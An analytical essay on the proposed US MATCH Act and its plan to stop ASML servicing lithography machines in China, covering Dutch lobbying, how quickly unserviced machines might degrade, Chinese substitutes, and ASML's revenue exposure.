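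Faisal (2026) reported in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April. Its supporters then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act. Because Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, a measure attached to it has a much better chance than one that must pass alone. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July the Senate was set to include the MATCH Act in its version. The Chinese embassy responded that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served nobody's interest.

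The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 according to Kirkwood (2026) in *NDAA Passes House With U.S.-Israel Military Merger*. Because the bill was vast, the vote is a poor measure of support for controls on ASML. In late November negotiators were still trying to attach the MATCH Act, with a target of 20 December. On 7 December Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reported that Congress was due to vote later that month. Negotiators can still change the servicing clause until that vote.

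### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government mainly objects to American law governing exports from other countries. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that each country is responsible for its own export controls. He said the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' security concerns but takes a "surgical" approach. Under European Union rules, he said, it treats countries alike and judges each application on its merits. A standing policy of refusing applications for China would be hard to reconcile with those rules.

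Sjoerdsma did not answer an MP who asked whether a ban on servicing machines already sold would force ASML to break its contracts. When MPs raised the risk of legal claims again, Sjoerdsma (2026) referred them in June to his earlier answers. In the same reply he described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries, and a planned list of foreign organisations that help carry out those laws. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could violate American law by repairing a machine in Shanghai, but refusing could put it on the Chinese list. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about what Beijing would do.

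By November, support for the bill was growing in Washington. Stanciuc linked this to press reports, unrelated to lithography, about a former Nvidia executive and a suspected Chinese spy. Quell reported that the Dutch cabinet had begun preparing for the bill to pass while working with Brussels to prevent it. According to Faisal, the cabinet also sought help from Germany and France, and Sjoerdsma said that if Congress adopted the bill, the cabinet would formally ask Washington not to enforce it.

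The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. He argued that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the US and China depend on Europe, and that the US would also suffer if ASML lost market share. In early December he announced a direct appeal to Congress, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported. Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington for two days. Darroch quoted him as saying the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect".

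It is less clear what the government would do if the law took effect. If it asked the American administration not to enforce the law, ASML would depend on that administration's goodwill. That goodwill might help, since some observers cited by Faisal say Washington may still grant servicing licences because a major disruption of Chinese chip output could raise inflation worldwide. The EU has an anti-coercion instrument, a law for retaliating against economic pressure from other countries, but in December 2024 Klever saw no reason to use it. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma said that European law offers ways to soften the effect of foreign rules, but would not say whether the government might use any of them.

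Europe has resisted this kind of American pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume, and the US withdrew its sanctions within months. ChinaTalk recalls the episode but doubts that it will be repeated, because European leaders regarded the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies. That understates what the Dutch have at stake, including control over their own export licences. But even if The Hague told ASML to carry on servicing, the company might well decide to stop, because it relies on American technology and the US could fine it or cut off its supplies.

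## What an end to servicing would do

The American campaign is based on the assumption that a machine cut off from ASML will eventually stop making advanced chips. Sterling examined that assumption in an explainer dated 4 April 2024. The Investing.com copy carries his byline, while BusinessLIVE, a South African site, credited its reprint only to Reuters.

Sterling gave the American reasoning in his own voice, writing that without spare parts and maintenance "at some point the machine would stop working" and the fab could no longer produce chips. Three days later Sterling (2024), in *Dutch set to comply with US demands on China exports*, wrote that ASML equipment "will break down over time if not maintained". But in the explainer he called the effect on Chinese chipmakers uncertain. These statements are compatible because "at some point" could mean six months or ten years, and how much a ban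 would achieve depends on that timing.

### How an unserviced machine declines

Sterling used an invented example in which a Chinese chipmaker has bought one of ASML's best immersion machines for $60 million, and then the licence to service it lapses. Paul Triolo, an American expert he consulted, described a decline over weeks or months. Triolo also noted that Chinese companies had generally found ways around US-led restrictions. The explainer then lists what would go wrong, without saying which details came from Triolo.

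An ASML machine would stop receiving software updates, so it would keep running but not at its best. Staff would be a smaller problem, because Chinese engineers already know how to operate the machines and a fab could hire those who could no longer work for ASML. A fab could also repair or replace some of the thousands of parts and take others from ASML machines it already has, though it could no longer make chips with the machines it stripped. Sterling wrote that there are no known alternatives for the highly specialised lenses and lasers.

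The point about lenses is well supported. In a 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar's committee, pointed out that ASML has only one supplier of lenses, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss couldn't deliver for a long period. But the explainer doesn't give failure rates for lenses or lasers, and the timetable depends heavily on them.

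ChinaTalk's *Lithography*, written when the Dutch controls were new, predicted that the machines would last longer than Triolo expected. It said that immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and for much longer without a new part. Fabs could also stockpile parts. Most parts fit both restricted and unrestricted models, so a fab could order one for an unrestricted machine and use it in a restricted one unless ASML kept track. Even so, ChinaTalk predicted that without spares, every machine would eventually sit idle.

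Triolo may have been describing a loss of performance, which would come well before a breakdown. Multipatterning depends on accurate overlay, so a badly maintained machine might become useless for 7-nanometre chips but still make 28-nanometre ones. In that case a ban would hurt advanced production first, as Washington intends. However, the fab could reserve its spare parts and best engineers for the advanced lines and let the ordinary ones decline.

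Sterling added that nobody had ever tried to run an advanced machine without ASML's help. ASML appears to have kept servicing its machines in China since then, so these forecasts remain largely untested.

### After the American engineers left

The closest precedent dates from October 2022, when the American ban on servicing advanced Chinese fabs took effect. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had started or were preparing to withdraw staff from YMTC, China's most advanced maker of memory chips. Lam's chief executive, Timothy Archer, confirmed that his company had "ceased shipments and support as required", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Lam expected to lose up to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023.

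Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that YMTC would eventually have to scale down or even stop production if its own engineers couldn't repair the machines. YMTC was still operating in 2025, when the House committee described it as China's largest producer of NAND flash memory. SMIC also kept going. *More China restrictions loom as ASML posts upbeat Q2 results* (van Gerven, 2024), citing earlier Bloomberg reporting, noted that SMIC made the 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's 2023 phone with the help of Applied Materials and Lam machines it had bought before the ban.

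Fouquet cited this precedent in November 2026 at an event with Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state. According to 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, he said that fabs using other toolmakers' machines were still running after the manufacturers stopped servicing the machines. If ASML's engineers left, he said, someone else would immediately service its machines under another brand.

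Fouquet has a business to protect, and Guancha's article argues openly against the American controls. Fouquet is right that the fabs survived, but the precedent is weaker than he suggests because the cut-off was only partial. The House committee found that the US government had licensed some exports to SMIC, and that SMIC and YMTC were each among every major toolmaker's 30 biggest Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024, though that period includes the months before the ban.

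Engineers from other countries also helped. American toolmakers complained about this, according to Bloomberg reporting that van Gerven cited. A ban that the Netherlands and Japan joined would remove much of that help. Lithography machines are also harder to replace with local substitutes than etching machines are, because Chinese toolmakers have won most of their market share outside lithography.

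### What SMIC makes on these machines

Fouquet predicted in 2024 that Chinese firms would get to 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometres at uneconomic yields. His prediction has held up so far on the first point. SMIC had already reached 7 nanometres with the Huawei chip. Van Gerven wrote in 2024 that experts thought 5-nanometre chips were within reach on DUV machines alone, and that there were reports of preparations for 3 nanometres.

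There is much less evidence on yields. Van Gerven said it was unclear at what scale and yield Chinese fabs could make these chips. Two years later, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described the process as costlier and lower-yielding, which fits Fouquet's prediction, but gave no figure. Poor economics haven't stopped production. Huawei's Ascend chips, which are central to China's AI industry, are made with this process.

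Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei makes vary widely. The House committee's report collected three for 2025:

| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US government | no more than 200,000 |
| Press reports | the equivalent of 250,000 of the 910C, Huawei's most powerful model |
| A separate analysis | 800,000 of the 910C, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory stays scarce |

Even the highest figure is far below the more than 14 million AI chips that the committee expected American companies to produce and deploy in the United States that year. Many of those chips were also two to four times as powerful as the 910C.

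The committee concluded that existing controls had worked to some extent and that stricter ones would work better. It also found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since 2020. But ASML was servicing its machines throughout that time, so this finding is evidence about restrictions on sales and is little help in predicting what would happen if servicing ended. The Ascend figures are also a poor measure of lithography, because the highest estimate depends on a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and shortages of it could limit output however well SMIC's machines were running.

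China clearly depends on ASML. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* (August 2026), installed ASML machines produce every advanced chip China makes. Faisal cited an estimate by the consultancy CTS that Chinese plants have 343 of ASML's immersion machines. If enough of them failed, China would have nothing comparable to replace them with.

Finding out whether they would fail would require knowing how fast overlay worsens on a machine that ASML no longer calibrates, how many hours the machine stands idle, and how long stocks of critical parts last. The most useful figure would be the yield on advanced chips before and after a loss of service. ASML and its Chinese customers probably have some of this information, but neither has much reason to publish it.

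### Chinese parts and Chinese machines

A ban would do less damage if Chinese companies could supply parts, or whole machines, before the installed ASML equipment wore out. Some of this work has begun. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes upgrades that improve the stability and throughput of installed machines, and says they could recover a meaningful amount of advanced capacity. This suggests Chinese engineers can do more than routine maintenance. Still, improving a working machine while ASML's support is available is easier than keeping one running for years without it.

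New Chinese machines are scarce. The production plan that lowered ASML's share price in July 2026 was for about five immersion machines that year and about 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Even if all 25 worked perfectly, they would equal only about 7% of the ASML fleet in China. It is also unclear who is making them. Tom's Hardware named Shanghai Aishengna, but 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a short Chinese technology item, said without citing a source that SMEE's immersion machine had entered mass production.

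A fab would also have to make the new machines work alongside its old ones. Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* explains that a new machine must match the overlay of the ASML machines around it, which takes years of calibration and software work. It says Nikon's immersion machines are cheaper than ASML's and at least as capable, yet Nikon has never taken much of the market. Some Chinese writers are also cautious. A Guangdong columnist quoted by Asia Times listed the obstacles to copying an ASML immersion machine, starting with the extreme precision required.

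ASML argues that a ban would speed up its Chinese rivals. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article that cites Reuters, reports that the company's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said this of the MATCH Act in October 2026. The House committee disagrees. It argues that Beijing already gives its toolmakers the highest priority and that they may be unable to absorb more money. The committee may be right about money, but Chinese toolmakers also need customers. A fab that can buy and maintain ASML machines has little reason to risk its production on untested Chinese ones, and a ban would take away the option of using ASML's.

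The most detailed version of ASML's argument comes from outside the company. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years of experience in the field, thinks that China is unlikely to develop advanced lithography quickly by itself, but that if ASML had to abandon its machines, Aishengna could service them, take them apart and collect operating data that even the fabs can't see today. Dassen similarly told analysts in 2024 that ASML still had "eyes on the tools", and Fouquet now says that the company would lose control over them if it left.

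This argument is stronger for some parts of the machine than for others. Taking a lens apart doesn't teach a company how to make one, and if Chinese firms could already make lenses and lasers of this quality, a ban would have little effect. Operating data would be more useful for calibration and software, which make overlay so hard to match. A ban would therefore most likely lead China to make fewer advanced chips for some years and to improve its own lithography faster than it otherwise would. Whether this is a good trade for Washington depends on how much those years matter. Supporters of the bill who expect AI to transform military power soon will think they matter a great deal.

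### What ASML could lose

Sterling expected the consequences for ASML to be "likely minor, at least at first". He put servicing at about 20% of the company's revenue. He also reported a 29% share for China in 2023, which Van Gerven gives as a share of machine sales alone. Neither figure shows what ASML earned from servicing in China, but if China's share of servicing revenue was also 29%, servicing there brought in about 6% of ASML's total revenue. The true figure was probably lower, because ASML's most expensive machines are all in other countries.

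China's share of ASML's revenue has changed a good deal since then. 快科技 put it at 33% in 2025, and Quell reported that ASML expects around 20% for 2026. Meanwhile, servicing has become more important to the company as a whole. In the third quarter of 2026, the division that services installed machines brought in €3.29 billion worldwide, or 28% of sales, according to Faisal.

IO+, drawing on Het Financieele Dagblad, reported that the usual estimate of the service revenue at risk in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but that ASML could lose as much as $9 billion in total Chinese sales. If China accounted for a fifth of sales at the pace of ASML's record third quarter, it would bring in about €9.3 billion a year. The larger estimate therefore covers most or all of ASML's business in China. ASML could lose that much if the US also banned new sales and Beijing retaliated, but an end to servicing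 alone would cost it far less.

The House committee's figures show how much the whole industry depends on China. The five largest toolmakers, including ASML, got $38 billion of revenue there in 2024, which was 39% of their combined total. Chinese purchases had grown by 66% in two years. China also bought more than half of the immersion machines ASML sold that year. The committee is campaigning for tighter controls, but it got these numbers from the companies.

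It also quoted Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that if China were excluded from growth, customers would build the fabs elsewhere. He thought there might be "a temporary hiccup" but that the outlook for 2030 would not change much. His view is awkward for ASML now that it is warning about lost sales, and the AI boom has probably made other buyers easier to find. But Wennink was talking about new fabs. Selling new machines in other countries would not replace the income from servicing machines already in China if ASML were no longer allowed to repair them.
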